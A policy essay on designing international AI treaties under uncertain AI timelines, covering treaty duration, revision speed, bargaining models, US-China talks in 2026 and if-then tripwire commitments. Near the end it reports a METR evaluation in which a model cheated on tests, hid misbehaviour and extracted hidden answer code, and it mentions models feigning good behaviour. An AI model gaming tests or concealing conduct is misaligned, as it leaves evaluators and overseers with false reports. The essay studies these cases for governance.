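In *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (2001), the political scientists Barbara Koremenos, Charles Lipson and Duncan Snidal try to explain why states choose such different provisions. They assume that governments design institutions deliberately to serve their own interests, and they offer 16 conjectures about which problems lead to which designs.

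"The Rational Design of International Institutions" distinguishes two kinds of flexibility. Adaptive flexibility lets a member respond to an unusual shock while the rules stay in place, as when a trade agreement allows temporary protection against a surge of steel imports. Transformative flexibility lets members rewrite the rules, for example through a clause that ends the agreement unless they renegotiate it. An AI agreement might need both, since a government under cyberattack may want a brief exemption, and a new way of building AI could make the whole agreement obsolete.

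Koremenos and her co-authors also distinguish three kinds of uncertainty. States that are unsure whether others will keep their promises should want a central body to gather information on compliance. States that are unsure what others really want should make membership demanding, so that only governments that share the aims will join. Flexibility is a response to the third kind, uncertainty about the consequences of cooperation and the conditions in which it will take place, which includes uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive. A government that mainly fears secret projects, though, gains little from a revision clause and more from inspectors.

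Two of their conjectures conflict in the case of AI. Uncertainty about the state of the world should lead states to make rules easier to change, but also to demand more power to block changes, because each fears what a majority might impose in circumstances it didn't foresee. Negotiators could try to satisfy both demands with a clause that allows broad revisions but requires unanimity, but the treaty would then be very hard to revise. The founders of the Antarctic Treaty met the two demands at different times. For the first thirty years only a unanimous vote could change the treaty, and after that a member could press for renegotiation under majority rule. Thirty years is too long for AI, since a treaty signed in 2027 would reach that stage in 2057, later than most median forecasts for AGI.

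Koremenos and her co-authors also expect larger groups to choose less flexible agreements, because renegotiation is harder with more members. Commodity agreements with about forty members come up for renegotiation much less often than monetary agreements among the G7. This favours starting an AI agreement with the few countries that build frontier systems or supply the chips, at least for the parts that will need frequent revision.

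Koremenos's *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001) formally models agreements that have a limited term and can then be renegotiated. States sign without knowing how the agreement will divide the gains, and they find out from experience. The less they know at the start, the more they gain from a limited term. They gain less from it when results also vary for reasons unrelated to the agreement, because they then learn less from experience. Koremenos finds that the founders of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty faced the uncertainty her model describes and chose the solution it predicts.

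AI fits the model only partly. Members of an AI agreement would learn from experience who benefits from it, but not when transformative AI will arrive. The agreement's record would also be very noisy. Three years without a catastrophe could mean that the rules worked, progress slowed, or the members were lucky. By Koremenos's reasoning, this noise weakens the case for renegotiating based on that record. It might be better to base scheduled revisions on tests of AI systems, which members can repeat and compare.

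### What treaties actually contain

To test such ideas, Koremenos collected a random sample of 234 agreements registered with the United Nations, concluded between 1925 and 2004 and covering economics, the environment, human rights and security. In *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (2019), she reports that 60% of them involved high uncertainty about the state of the world. Her coders applied this label when shocks could substantially change who gains, or when nobody could be sure how the agreement would work in practice, and both would be true of an AI treaty.

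Most of the agreements studied in *The Continent of International Law* (2016) have an end date, including over 80% of the economic agreements and just over half of the environmental ones. According to the opening chapter, *(Re)discovering the continent*, the average agreement also has a withdrawal clause but no escape clause. The book's statistical tests strongly support the prediction that high uncertainty leads states to choose agreements of limited duration. This contradicts a common view in international relations that governments make promises credible by binding themselves permanently.

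Her best example is the coffee trade. In 1962 exporting and importing countries agreed on export quotas to raise and steady the price. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers, whose output was growing fast, did not want to be stuck with small ones. A limited term made agreement possible, since each government could accept its quota for a few years and bargain again later. The members cooperated for decades through a series of short agreements, changing the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983. Brazil's share fell from 39.2% to 30.8% between the first and last of these agreements.

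Countries negotiating an AI treaty could have a similar dispute. A country that leads in 2027 would want limits that preserve its lead, and one that expects to catch up by 2035 would not accept those limits permanently. If the treaty lasted only a few years, both could sign it without agreeing on what will happen later.

The data are limited as evidence for design. They show what governments chose, but much less about whether agreements with end dates worked better than those without. *Uncertainty, Context, and the Duration of International Agreements* also offers another explanation for duration, arguing that the legal and institutional setting in which states negotiate significantly influences it. Finally, coffee agreements regulate a market that governments can observe from outside, whereas research inside an AI company is much harder to observe.

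### Revision times and doubling times

A revision procedure is useful only if it is fast enough to keep up with what it regulates. The table compares the procedures above with a hypothetical measure of AI capability that doubles every four months. That rate is close to several recent estimates for METR's time horizon, but it is used here as an assumption and not as a forecast.

| Procedure | Time | Doublings | Growth in the measure |
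|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal adjustment, from adoption to effect | 8 months | 2 | 4-fold |
| Yearly review | 12 months | 3 | 8-fold |
| Montreal adjustment, including six months' notice | 14 months | 3.5 | 11-fold |
| Tacit acceptance at the IMO | 18 to 24 months | 4.5 to 6 | 23- to 64-fold |
| Five-year review | 60 months | 15 | 33,000-fold |
| IMO charter amendment of 1993 | 9 years | 27 | 130 million-fold |

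It would be unreasonable to expect a trend to hold for 27 doublings, and perhaps even for 15. Even if the measure doubled only every seven months, a five-year cycle would span more than eight doublings. If members review the rules once a year and a change takes eight months to come into force, a problem that appears just after a review can persist for 20 months, or five doublings at a rate of one every four months.

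Much shorter cycles are possible within a single country. In *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, Xavier (2026) proposes that public bodies review their AI rules every three or six months, with each review covering all incidents, near misses and model updates, but doesn't test the proposal. Extending the proposal to agreements between states would be difficult, because every change needs notice, translation, domestic consultation and often new national regulations. A small technical committee might manage a quarterly review if governments had already authorised it to act, but a conference of 190 states could not.

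Counting doublings overstates how often the right rule changes, because some rules, such as a duty to report serious accidents, stay useful however capable AI becomes. Drafters can also write limits that adjust automatically. If inspectors examine the ten most capable systems each year, nobody has to amend the treaty when those systems improve, whereas a limit fixed at 10²⁴ training operations may need frequent changes. But a limit based on rank can cover the wrong systems, since the tenth most capable system may be harmless in one year and the fiftieth dangerous in another.

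### Adaptive policy pathways

Slow procedures do less harm if governments have agreed on the next step before they need it. The Dutch water researcher Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues developed a planning method for this called adaptive policy pathways. Planners list the measures that could meet a goal and work out the conditions in which each would stop working. They then map which measures they could switch to from each one.

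The method suits an unknown arrival date because it ties each measure to a condition instead of a year. A dike built for half a metre of sea-level rise is adequate until the sea has risen that far, whether that happens in 2060 or 2110. The planners need to know the limit and how long the replacement takes to build, but they don't have to agree on the date.

Work on a new rule has to begin before AI capability reaches the limit of the present one. If a measure of capability doubles every *D* months and the present rule works up to a level *M*, a successor that takes *L* months to prepare must be started when the measure reaches *M* / 2^(*L*/*D*). The sketch below applies this to an imaginary international standards body for AI testing. Its measure of capability is the length of task that the best systems can complete, with a doubling time of four months. The first limit is close to what METR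 says its present tests can reliably measure, and the other figures are invented.

| Measure | Works for tasks up to | Time to prepare the next measure | Start preparing at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies run shared public tests and publish the results | 16 hours | 8 months | 4 hours |
| Independent assessors run secret tests | 170 hours | 12 months | 21 hours |
| Assessors work inside companies and observe training | 2,000 hours | 24 months | 31 hours |
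| Governments license each large project | | | |

On these numbers, governments would have to start preparing the licensing system when AI can do 31-hour tasks, while the secret tests are still working and before the assessors have moved into the companies. If the doubling time were seven months, governments could wait until AI can do tasks of about 186 hours, shortly after the secret tests had stopped working. When progress is fast, a body therefore has to prepare several stages at once. If it waited for each measure to fail before planning the next, it would fall further behind each time.

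Haasnoot's method works best where planners can see the limit approaching. Sea level rises slowly and anyone can measure it, but a new training method might take AI from below one limit to above the next within a few months. A standards body also can't carry out the whole sequence by itself. It can write better tests, but only governments can create a licensing system, and they may refuse when the time comes. Agreeing on the sequence in advance doesn't bind governments to follow it, but they would have texts and trained staff ready if they did.

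### What flexibility costs

Easy revision can weaken a commitment. A government is less likely to close a laboratory or give up chips for rules that might be gone in two years, and companies may keep forbidden projects ready to restart. Koremenos replies that a permanent treaty isn't necessarily a serious one. She thinks the coffee agreements required governments to change more than the vague, permanent convention on racial discrimination did. She also thinks states have good reason to keep a demanding promise for a limited time if they can renegotiate afterwards.

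This argument depends on governments caring about the next agreement. A coffee exporter that exceeded its quota gained some money and risked a worse deal later. A government that expects two years of secret AI development to give it a decisive lead may not care what happens at renewal. A well-chosen term does little to deter such a government, so the agreement depends on inspectors finding the project early. An approaching end date could make things worse, since members would want a large stock of chips in case the talks failed. Negotiators could reduce this danger by letting the agreement continue unless a majority votes to end it.

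A limited term may also shorten the first negotiation. James Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) models cooperation as a bargain over terms followed by a long period in which each side is tempted to cheat. Sides that expect a long relationship have more to lose by cheating, but they also bargain harder at the start because they will live with the result for longer. Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff (2015), in *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?*, found that agreements without an end date took twice as long to negotiate as limited, short-term ones. Part of the difference may arise because easier subjects lead to both quicker talks and shorter terms. If limited terms do speed up negotiation, they are valuable when the arrival date is unknown, because each year saved raises the chance of being ready in time.

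The quick start causes problems later because every renewal reopens the question of who gets what, and a member whose cooperation is essential can hold up the deal to demand a larger share. The United States and China could both do this in AI. Renewal talks might also coincide with a crisis over Taiwan or an alarming new AI system, when agreement would be hardest and most needed. Negotiating subjects separately would help, because members could then revise test methods every few months without reopening the question of how many chips each country may own.

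Frequent technical revision favors whoever has the most experts. Much of the relevant evidence is inside AI companies, so a committee that rewrites its tests every quarter would depend on their staff. Few small countries could afford to send specialists to every meeting. Voting rules can give powerful states a similar advantage. The IMO's tonnage condition lets states with half the world's merchant fleet block an amendment. A similar condition based on computing power could give a veto to the one or two countries that the rules are mainly meant to restrain. The Montreal Protocol's requirement of majorities in two separate groups is a better model. An AI institution could have one group for countries that develop frontier AI and another for the rest.

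Rules may also weaken in steps too small to provoke much resistance, as each exemption for a useful project makes the next one harder to refuse. Making rules easier to tighten than to loosen would help prevent this. For example, a committee could lower a limit by a two-thirds vote but need near-unanimity to raise it. If transformative AI arrives late, however, the same protection would preserve rules that nobody needs. This is a real risk, since international lawyers once debated regimes for weather control and even a treaty on the centre of the Earth, as Maas (2024) recalls in *Crafting International Institutions for Advanced AI*. A fairer compromise is to let urgent restrictions take effect at once but expire after a year or so unless members confirm them. The thirty days in MIRI's draft treaty seem too short for this, because a single reluctant government could simply wait for the restriction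 to expire.

### What should be hard to change

i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions* reproduces a shipping convention's amendment procedure, under which a change to an article binds only the governments that accept it, while technical annexes are easier to change. An AI treaty could be divided the same way. Its articles could contain its purpose, the voting rules, the inspectors' right of access and the conditions for leaving. Numerical limits, test methods and lists of facilities would go in annexes. The voting rules need the most protection, because a majority that can rewrite them can remove every other safeguard.

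Even provisions that are meant to be hard to change should not be nearly impossible to change. Maas points out that the initial structure of an AI regime may be critical because states can't always amend it easily later. IMO members, for example, waited 17 years to give a committee permanent status. The inspectors' powers are the most difficult case. A government under suspicion can lobby to reduce them if they are easy to change, but if they are too hard to change, inspectors may lack essential powers for decades, as the IAEA's did. Drafters could use the articles to give inspectors a broad right to examine any facility capable of developing a prohibited system, and leave the list of such facilities and the methods of examining them to an annex.

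The annex procedure should also let members replace the measure on which a limit is based. Parties to the Montreal Protocol can adjust the quantity of a listed chemical but not add a new one, and an AI treaty copied from it might let members lower a limit on training computation without letting them regulate anything else. Xavier notes that much recent progress has come from improving models after their initial training and from giving them more computation while they work on a problem, so rules based only on the scale of training are likely to be incomplete. Such rules might miss the most dangerous systems even if members revised the limit every six months.

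## Bargaining between states that expect different dates

Governments negotiating over AI will disagree about when transformative AI will arrive, how much it will matter and who will build it first. If they can't tell who will gain, they may accept fairer rules, but if they value the issue very differently, they may refuse to sign, or sign and later want to leave.

### The veil of uncertainty

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls asked what rules people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. This "veil of ignorance" is a thought experiment, since real negotiators know whom they represent. In *The Reason of Rules* (1985), the economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan described a more realistic "veil of uncertainty". The political scientist Oran Young explains in *Political leadership and regime formation* (1991) that negotiators behind this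 veil know who they are but find it hard to predict how an arrangement will affect them over time.

A state that could end up on either side of a rule has a selfish reason to want a fair one. Suppose two countries can either race to build advanced AI, in which case the winner gets 100 and the loser gets nothing, or cooperate and get 60 each. The total is higher if they cooperate because they don't spend resources on the race. A government that gives itself a chance *q* of winning expects 100*q* from racing, so it prefers to cooperate as long as *q* is below 60%. If both governments think the odds are about even, both cooperate. If each thinks it has a 70% chance, both race, even though at least one of them must be overestimating its chance.

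Agreement is also easier when a country both contributes to a problem and suffers from it. Young (1989), in *The politics of international regime formation*, gives the example of West Germany, which was a major source of acid rain and was also badly harmed by it. He thinks this made the problem easier to solve in Europe than in North America. A country with strong AI companies and poorly defended hospitals would have similarly mixed interests.

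*Transnational Public Goods* (2001) models the veil mathematically, using problems such as disease control, peacekeeping and defence against computer viruses. It finds that countries can do better with "correlated" strategies than when each responds to what it expects the others to do. In a correlated strategy, the players let a shared signal, such as a coin toss, decide who does what. Neither player knows before the toss which role it will get, so both can accept a plan that one of them will later find burdensome. The race to build transformative AI is a poor signal for this purpose because each country can spend money to improve its odds.

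The veil also thins as AI approaches the threshold, because governments will have a better idea of who will cross it first. Fair rules should therefore be easier to agree on early, and easier if they will last a long time, since the lead could change hands. This argument for long agreements conflicts with Koremenos's finding that uncertain states tend to choose agreements of limited duration. A short term limits the loss of a state that wrongly predicts who will lead, but it also makes the leader easier to predict. Today's leader can be fairly confident that it will still lead in three years, and will want a three-year treaty to reflect its lead.

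Young (1991) argues that leadership is critical to whether this kind of bargaining succeeds. One form is structural leadership, in which a powerful state uses its resources to bring others to an agreement. The United States is the obvious candidate in AI, but it also has more reason than any other country to expect to win.

### An example with two states

Suppose State A thinks transformative AI has a 40% chance of arriving by 2031, and State B thinks the chance is 5%. They are considering a rule that limits what each may do with it. If AI arrives, each state loses 100 by obeying the rule and gains 150 if the other obeys. Each also loses 2 by negotiating, whatever happens.

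If the rule applies only once AI arrives, its value to a state is *p* × (150 − 100) − 2, where *p* is that state's estimate of the chance of arrival. If the rule applies from today, each state loses the 100 for certain but gains the 150 only if AI arrives, so the value is 150*p* − 100 − 2.

| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of arrival by 2031 | 40% | 5% |
| Rule that applies on arrival, before negotiating costs | 20 | 2.5 |
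| Rule that applies on arrival, after negotiating costs | 18 | 0.5 |
| Rule that applies from today, after negotiating costs | −42 | −94.5 |

Both states sign the first rule but refuse the second, which imposes limits from today. Even State A, which expects AI early, would accept the second rule only if it thought the chance of arrival was above 68%.

State B only just signs. If it put the chance of arrival below 4%, it would stay away because the talks would not be worth the effort, even though it does not object to the rule. Making negotiations less burdensome would therefore bring in more sceptical governments.

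The example assumes that both states can tell when AI has arrived and that both then obey. Each would be tempted to cheat, since it would gain 150 and give up nothing if the other obeyed. If a state that obeys while the other cheats still makes the full sacrifice, State A needs to be at least 70% sure that State B will comply. State B needs to be more than 93% sure of State A, because it expects so little from the agreement that even a small risk of betrayal outweighs the gain. The government that takes AI less seriously may therefore have the greater need for good verification.

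Suppose State B adopts State A's 40% forecast. The agreement becomes worth 20 to it instead of 2.5, so it has more reason to stay. But if it also decides that obeying would cost it 200, the expected value becomes 0.4 × (150 − 200), or −20, and it wants to leave. If it had raised its cost estimate but kept its 5% forecast, the expected loss would have been only 2.5, which might be too little to justify the diplomatic trouble of leaving.

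States can therefore disagree about the date as long as they agree about what the event would mean for them. Young, in *International Regimes*, argues that international arrangements depend on the parties' expectations continuing to converge. In this example, the states' expectations about how each will behave when AI arrives have to converge.

State B might double its estimate of what it loses by obeying the agreement because it has taken the lead. Suppose the state that is ahead when AI arrives loses 200 by obeying, and the state that is behind loses nothing. A state that thinks it has a 50% chance of leading expects to lose 100, as in the original example. Once it puts that chance above 75%, its expected loss exceeds the 150 it gains from the other state's restraint. Governments are reluctant to sign at all because they fear the agreement might bind them just before they would have won.

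State A could offer State B compensation for staying in the agreement. If State A is sure that it will trail, it gives up nothing by obeying and the agreement is worth 60 to it (0.4 × 150), so it could offer up to 60 to cover State B's loss of 20. The compensation need not involve AI. In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Leicht thinks the help the United States wants from other countries is in areas such as manufacturing, export controls, military bases and intelligence. But a state that expects AI to give it lasting dominance would value what it gives up by obeying at far more than 200, so no realistic offer would be enough.

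Different forecasts can make a bargain easier. Suppose State A asks State B to promise restraint when transformative AI arrives, and offers money now instead of a matching promise. At its 5% forecast, State B expects the promise to cost it 5, while State A expects it to be worth 60. Any payment between 5 and 60 leaves both better off by their own estimates. But State A would be wise to pay in instalments. If State B later came to share State A's forecast, it would expect the promise to cost it 40, and it might break the promise if it had already been paid in full.

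### Governments that "wake up" to AI

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, expects many governments to change their minds as State B did, and more than once. He calls this "waking up" to the effects of AI. Each time, a government revises its view of which risks are real and which benefits it must not miss, and it may then reopen earlier agreements. Since treaties take months or years to negotiate and AI changes quickly, he thinks few negotiations could finish before governments wake up again.

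Leicht argues that governments still don't fully grasp the importance of AI, and cites their muted response to the American "diffusion framework", a plan that divided the world into three tiers and gave only the first unlimited access to the best AI chips. If other governments had understood how much those chips would matter to their economies and security, he argues, they would have contested their placement. India would have tried hard to stay out of the second tier, and the EU would have protested at having its members split between tiers. But governments may have had other reasons for keeping quiet, such as not wanting to provoke Washington, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

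Leicht's main example is the EU's AI Act, which started as a technical law on a marginal subject. Once AI became a mainstream concern, politicians began to see the Act as economic policy with some security implications, so compromises that officials had reached on regulatory grounds lost much of their value. AI also became important enough to affect elections, and decisions moved from advisers in technical ministries to ministers and heads of government, who had little reason to trust bargains made by people with different priorities. The EU revised the law's structure, and by Leicht's account the Act almost failed.

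The EU law did pass, though, so the example shows that an awakening can disrupt a negotiation, but not that it will usually destroy one. A treaty between rivals would probably be more fragile, because the EU has a parliament, common institutions and voting rules that let it adopt a law over some members' objections, while the United States or China could end a negotiation by walking out.

The two-state example suggests another limit to the argument. A government that learns only that AI is coming sooner has more reason to keep a good agreement, but the agreement is in danger if the government also comes to think it would lose more by complying. Leicht gives a reason to expect this. To check compliance, outsiders might need access to a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) and to the way its developer trained it. Even disclosing a model's size could help a rival. As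 governments realise how valuable their best models are, they guard them more closely and have more to lose from verification.

Governments have abandoned older agreements after changing their minds about what was at stake. Young's 1989 article mentions that the United States refused to ratify a 1984 protocol extending the treaty on northern fur seals. A common explanation is that seal numbers had fallen sharply and many American animal rights advocates had come to think the treaty inadequate. On this account, the agreement ended partly because new evidence made the problem look more serious.

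Events in 2026 offer a partial test of Leicht's argument. Washington and Beijing paid much more attention to AI, partly because of incidents such as the one in July, when nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. In September the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. As Leicht would have predicted, the deal was narrow, bilateral and packaged with tariff cuts. But it survived the next two months, even as Washington tightened restrictions on chips for China.

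This is weak evidence against him, because the deal contained very little that either side could want to reopen. The governments had not settled which incidents they would report. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, as saying that each country would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then need to agree on a threshold for telling each other. An agreement that requires one of them to give something up would be a better test. The slow ratification of the Council of Europe's AI convention also fits Leicht's account, but ordinary delay would explain it just as well.

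Leicht doubts that negotiators can solve the problem by choosing the right experts at the start. If governments send security officials and AI disrupts the labour market first, the talks have to restart with different people. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, recommend that each delegation include both senior officials and technical experts, and point to a stalled 2024 meeting in Geneva. Involving political leaders early should make them less likely to disown what their experts have agreed, but it can't prevent a new government from taking a different view.

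### Forecasts that change what they predict

A government that announces it expects transformative AI soon may change the arrival date, because forecasts can attract investment or prompt regulation. Sarma and colleagues note that pessimistic forecasts can reduce investment or make people complacent.

Their main example is Moore's Law, which began as Intel co-founder Gordon Moore's observation about how quickly computer chips were improving. The American semiconductor industry then used it as the baseline for its technology roadmaps, and firms, investors and governments planned around it. Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew it would fall behind if it did not keep pace.

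Sarma and colleagues use Moore's Law to show that a shared forecast can help people coordinate, for instance on safety research or on preparing regulation. But Moore's Law also worked through competition. Each chip company kept up the pace because it feared that the others would, and a widely believed forecast of AI by 2030 could have the same effect on governments.

A state's forecast of when transformative AI will arrive can lead to a race or to cooperation, probably depending on what governments think will happen when it does. Suppose State A announces a 40% chance of arrival by a given date and starts a crash programme. State B then has reason to raise its own estimate, both because State A may know something and because State A's spending could bring the date forward. If State B thinks the first country to build transformative AI will gain a lasting advantage, it will start its own programme,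 which brings the date closer still. If it thinks nobody could control the result, the same forecast is a reason to negotiate. A government that wants cooperation should therefore explain why it fears transformative AI as well as when it expects it.

Governments also have reasons to mislead each other. State A wants State B to take AI seriously enough to negotiate, but not so seriously that it joins the race. It may therefore exaggerate the danger while hiding its own companies' progress. State B would be right to discount such warnings from a rival, even if they were true. Forecasts from an independent body would be more credible, although Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, so they may all be wrong in the same direction. Two governments that relied on the same few experts could therefore agree on a wrong date.

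Sarma and colleagues suggest making forecasts conditional, so that they show how the timeline would change under different investments or diplomatic arrangements. This would suit a negotiation well, because negotiators can't judge what an agreement would achieve from forecasts that leave out government intervention, like the AI Futures Project's. A pair of forecasts, such as 2030 with a race and 2036 with an agreement, would show them how long an agreement would delay transformative AI, and that the date depends partly on their decisions.

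### What Washington and Beijing said in 2026

American and Chinese leaders often spoke about AI in 2026, but mostly about its importance and who was ahead. Their main public statements gave no year for the arrival of transformative AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that their new forum, the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", would meet by November. The forum's name is not a forecast, because President Trump uses "superintelligence" to mean AI in general. He thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, and kept the term "artificial intelligence" in its own statement.

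The American statements combine confidence with worry. The Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI race?* opens with a clip of Trump saying that AI may be bigger than anything else and that "we are leading China by a lot". In June his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described China getting ahead as the biggest risk on AI, according to the headline of Seth (2026), *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*. Both men treat AI chiefly as a contest that the United States must win. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

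China's leaders did not publicly claim to be ahead, but state media and commentators suggested that Washington was losing its advantage. According to a July report in Asia Times (2026), they said the Trump administration had sought talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand. Shortly before the report, China had formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, most of them in the Global South. Commentators also expected more American restrictions. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official quoted by VOA, believes that the United States is still ahead but that China is close enough to think it can catch up.

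If both governments believe this, the veil of uncertainty does little to help them. In the earlier example, a state stays in the agreement only while it puts its chance of leading below 75%. If Washington put its chance at 80%, it would refuse equal limits, even if Beijing thought the odds were 50-50 and was willing to sign. These percentages are invented, and public statements are a poor guide to what officials think, because leaders have reasons to sound confident to voters and rivals whatever their intelligence services tell them.

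The two governments came closest to agreement on dangers neither wanted. On 10 November Bessent said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings, and that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. He also said they should have "no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent told CNBC that when Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen nine days later, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also cites the Chinese state news agency, which quoted Xi as saying the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

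Neither leader said what this would require. Realitatea's *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi* reports that Trump told NBC both wanted at least minimal safeguards but, when asked what those would be, said they had not gone into definitions. The competition over chips also continued. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that Washington had tightened its restrictions days before the summit and China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures. China's account of the meeting still promised greater cooperation on AI.

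So far, the two governments have agreed only on measures that would not slow either of them down. MacCarthy and Schonander had recommended roughly this in July. They wanted a modest exchange of technical practices that excluded export controls and Chinese access to American models. Such an exchange can start without a common forecast, and it might help with the more important disagreement. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, told VOA that the most realistic first step was for each country to explain how it sees the risks of advanced AI. Washington and Beijing could then each learn whether the other regards the arrival of transformative AI mainly as a prize or as a danger.

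## Obligations that start when a capability is observed

Governments that disagree about when transformative AI will arrive can still sign the same treaty if its obligations start with a specific event, such as a test showing that an AI system can guide an amateur through making a biological weapon.

Such conditional commitments entered AI policy through rules that companies began publishing in late 2023. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024), Holden Karnofsky gives their general form. If a model has a certain capability, which he calls a tripwire, the developer must have certain safeguards in place and must delay release or further development until it does. His main example is a model that advises someone with perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no expertise, so well that the person has a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon.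 The developer could release this model only if determined users reliably failed to get such advice from it, and would have to store it where terrorists were very unlikely to steal it.

Karnofsky thinks this could be an appealing compromise. People who believe the capability is imminent would expect serious safeguards soon, while people who believe it is far off would expect to do little more than test for it.

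The arrival date still matters because some safeguards take years to develop. Karnofsky suggests that companies forecast when they will reach a tripwire and staff their safety teams accordingly. Governments would have to make similar forecasts to staff an inspectorate. A government that expects transformative AI in 2050 might therefore sign the treaty but refuse to fund the inspectors.

In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), Karnofsky sets out what makes a good tripwire. The capability should be one that might emerge fairly soon and could plausibly lead to enormous damage, for example by creating a real chance of losses above $100 billion. Its description should be clear enough to guide the design of a test. The safeguards it calls for should also be difficult or costly, since developers can adopt cheap ones now.

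Karnofsky recommends pairing each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that is practical to run. For the weapons example, testers might see whether a model can guide an amateur through a safe laboratory task that is just as difficult. A model that passes might still be harmless in the real world, but nobody would have a practical way to show it, so he would act as if it were dangerous. Cheaper, easier tests are useful for ruling models out, because a model that fails one will probably fail the limit eval.

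### The parts of an international trigger

Karnofsky wrote mainly about companies, which currently run most of these tests on their own models. A treaty would have to settle seven questions that a company can leave to its managers. The right-hand column below adapts his weapons example, using invented institutions and deadlines.

| Part | What the treaty must settle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | What testers measure | Share of amateurs who complete the safe laboratory task with the model's help |
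| Threshold | Which result counts | 10%, and clearly more than amateurs without the model |
| Measurer | Who runs the test | Two national AI institutes, working separately |
| Declaring body | Who decides that the threshold has been crossed | An expert panel, by majority, without members from the developer's country |
| Response | What then becomes compulsory | Secure storage, and no release while testers can still get the advice |
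| Time limit | How fast each step must happen | 14 days to declare, 30 days to comply |
| End condition | When the duty lapses | Testers fail for six months to get the advice, or controls on DNA synthesis make it useless |

*Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty (linkpost TIME)* (2024) would have countries promise to act when AI comes too close to escaping human control, and would let national AI safety institutes decide how close is too close. One reader objected that this postpones the crucial detail. Delegating the threshold is reasonable because experts can revise a number faster than diplomats can, but the treaty needs a default number so that the obligation to act can still be triggered if the institutes never agree.

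A reader of another version, *There Is a Solution to AI's Existential Risk Problem*, asked whether the plan was to race to the brink and hope to stop there. Karnofsky addresses this problem with a buffer, making the safeguards compulsory when tests suggest that a model is nearing the tripwire, before it has clearly crossed it.

### Starting a review or starting an obligation

Some triggers only require the parties to meet and reconsider their rules, while others change what a developer may do. A duty to notify falls between these two. Mengesha points to the International Health Regulations, which set time limits for passing on warnings of disease outbreaks. Mengesha also points to the IAEA's standard scale for nuclear incidents, which means governments don't have to argue during a crisis about what a report means.

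Sarma and colleagues suggest two triggers for AI: a demonstration that AI systems can complete multiweek software projects by themselves, and the substantial automation of more than half of AI research. Either event would start a review in which officials would revise plans that assume transformative AI is far away, but it would not oblige anyone to stop training a model.

In the same report, they warn against treating such indicators as "trip wires" that automatically set off a response. They note that AI has passed professional examinations and outgrown tests meant to last for years, but no single milestone led to a dramatic change in policy. They add that thresholds are hard to specify in advance, that experts dispute their significance when AI reaches them, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee.

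The historical point is weaker than it looks, because governments had not promised to act when AI passed an examination. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* draws the opposite lesson from similar history. Someone writing in 2020 might have promised to pause AI development if models seemed to deceive people or feign good behaviour. Models have since done these things or come close, so the post argues that companies should pause now.

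But a promise written in 2020 might have been a bad one. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on tests and concealed misbehaviour, but was partly reassured that OpenAI had noticed and reported such conduct. METR would worry more if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. A trigger based on visible deception would be more likely to take effect in the first, less worrying case than in the second. This supports the warning that a threshold's meaning is hard to fix in advance.

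However, Sarma and colleagues are mostly advising one government, which can meet after an event and decide how to respond. If a treaty leaves the response open, states must negotiate it after the event, when they know better who is ahead, and whoever is ahead can stall. An automatic response is therefore more valuable in a treaty than in national policy. It would be easier to accept if it were short, such as a 60-day freeze on larger training runs that members could lift early by a two-thirds vote. The case against automatic triggers remains strong for anything as burdensome and lasting as a ban.

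A treaty can also use two thresholds. Members could start a review on weak evidence, because a mistake would lead only to an unnecessary meeting, and impose compulsory measures once a model passes a limit eval.

### Measuring a multiweek project

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June shows how hard the multiweek trigger would be to apply. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its estimated 50% time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, depended on how METR scored the cheating.

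| Treatment of cheating | Estimate | 95% interval | In 40-hour weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 0.3 |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 1.8 |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | | Nearly 7 |

A body applying the multiweek trigger would have concluded that the model was well below the threshold, close to it or far past it, depending on which of the three numbers it used. METR considers none of them robust. The test also had few hard tasks left, since only five of its 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

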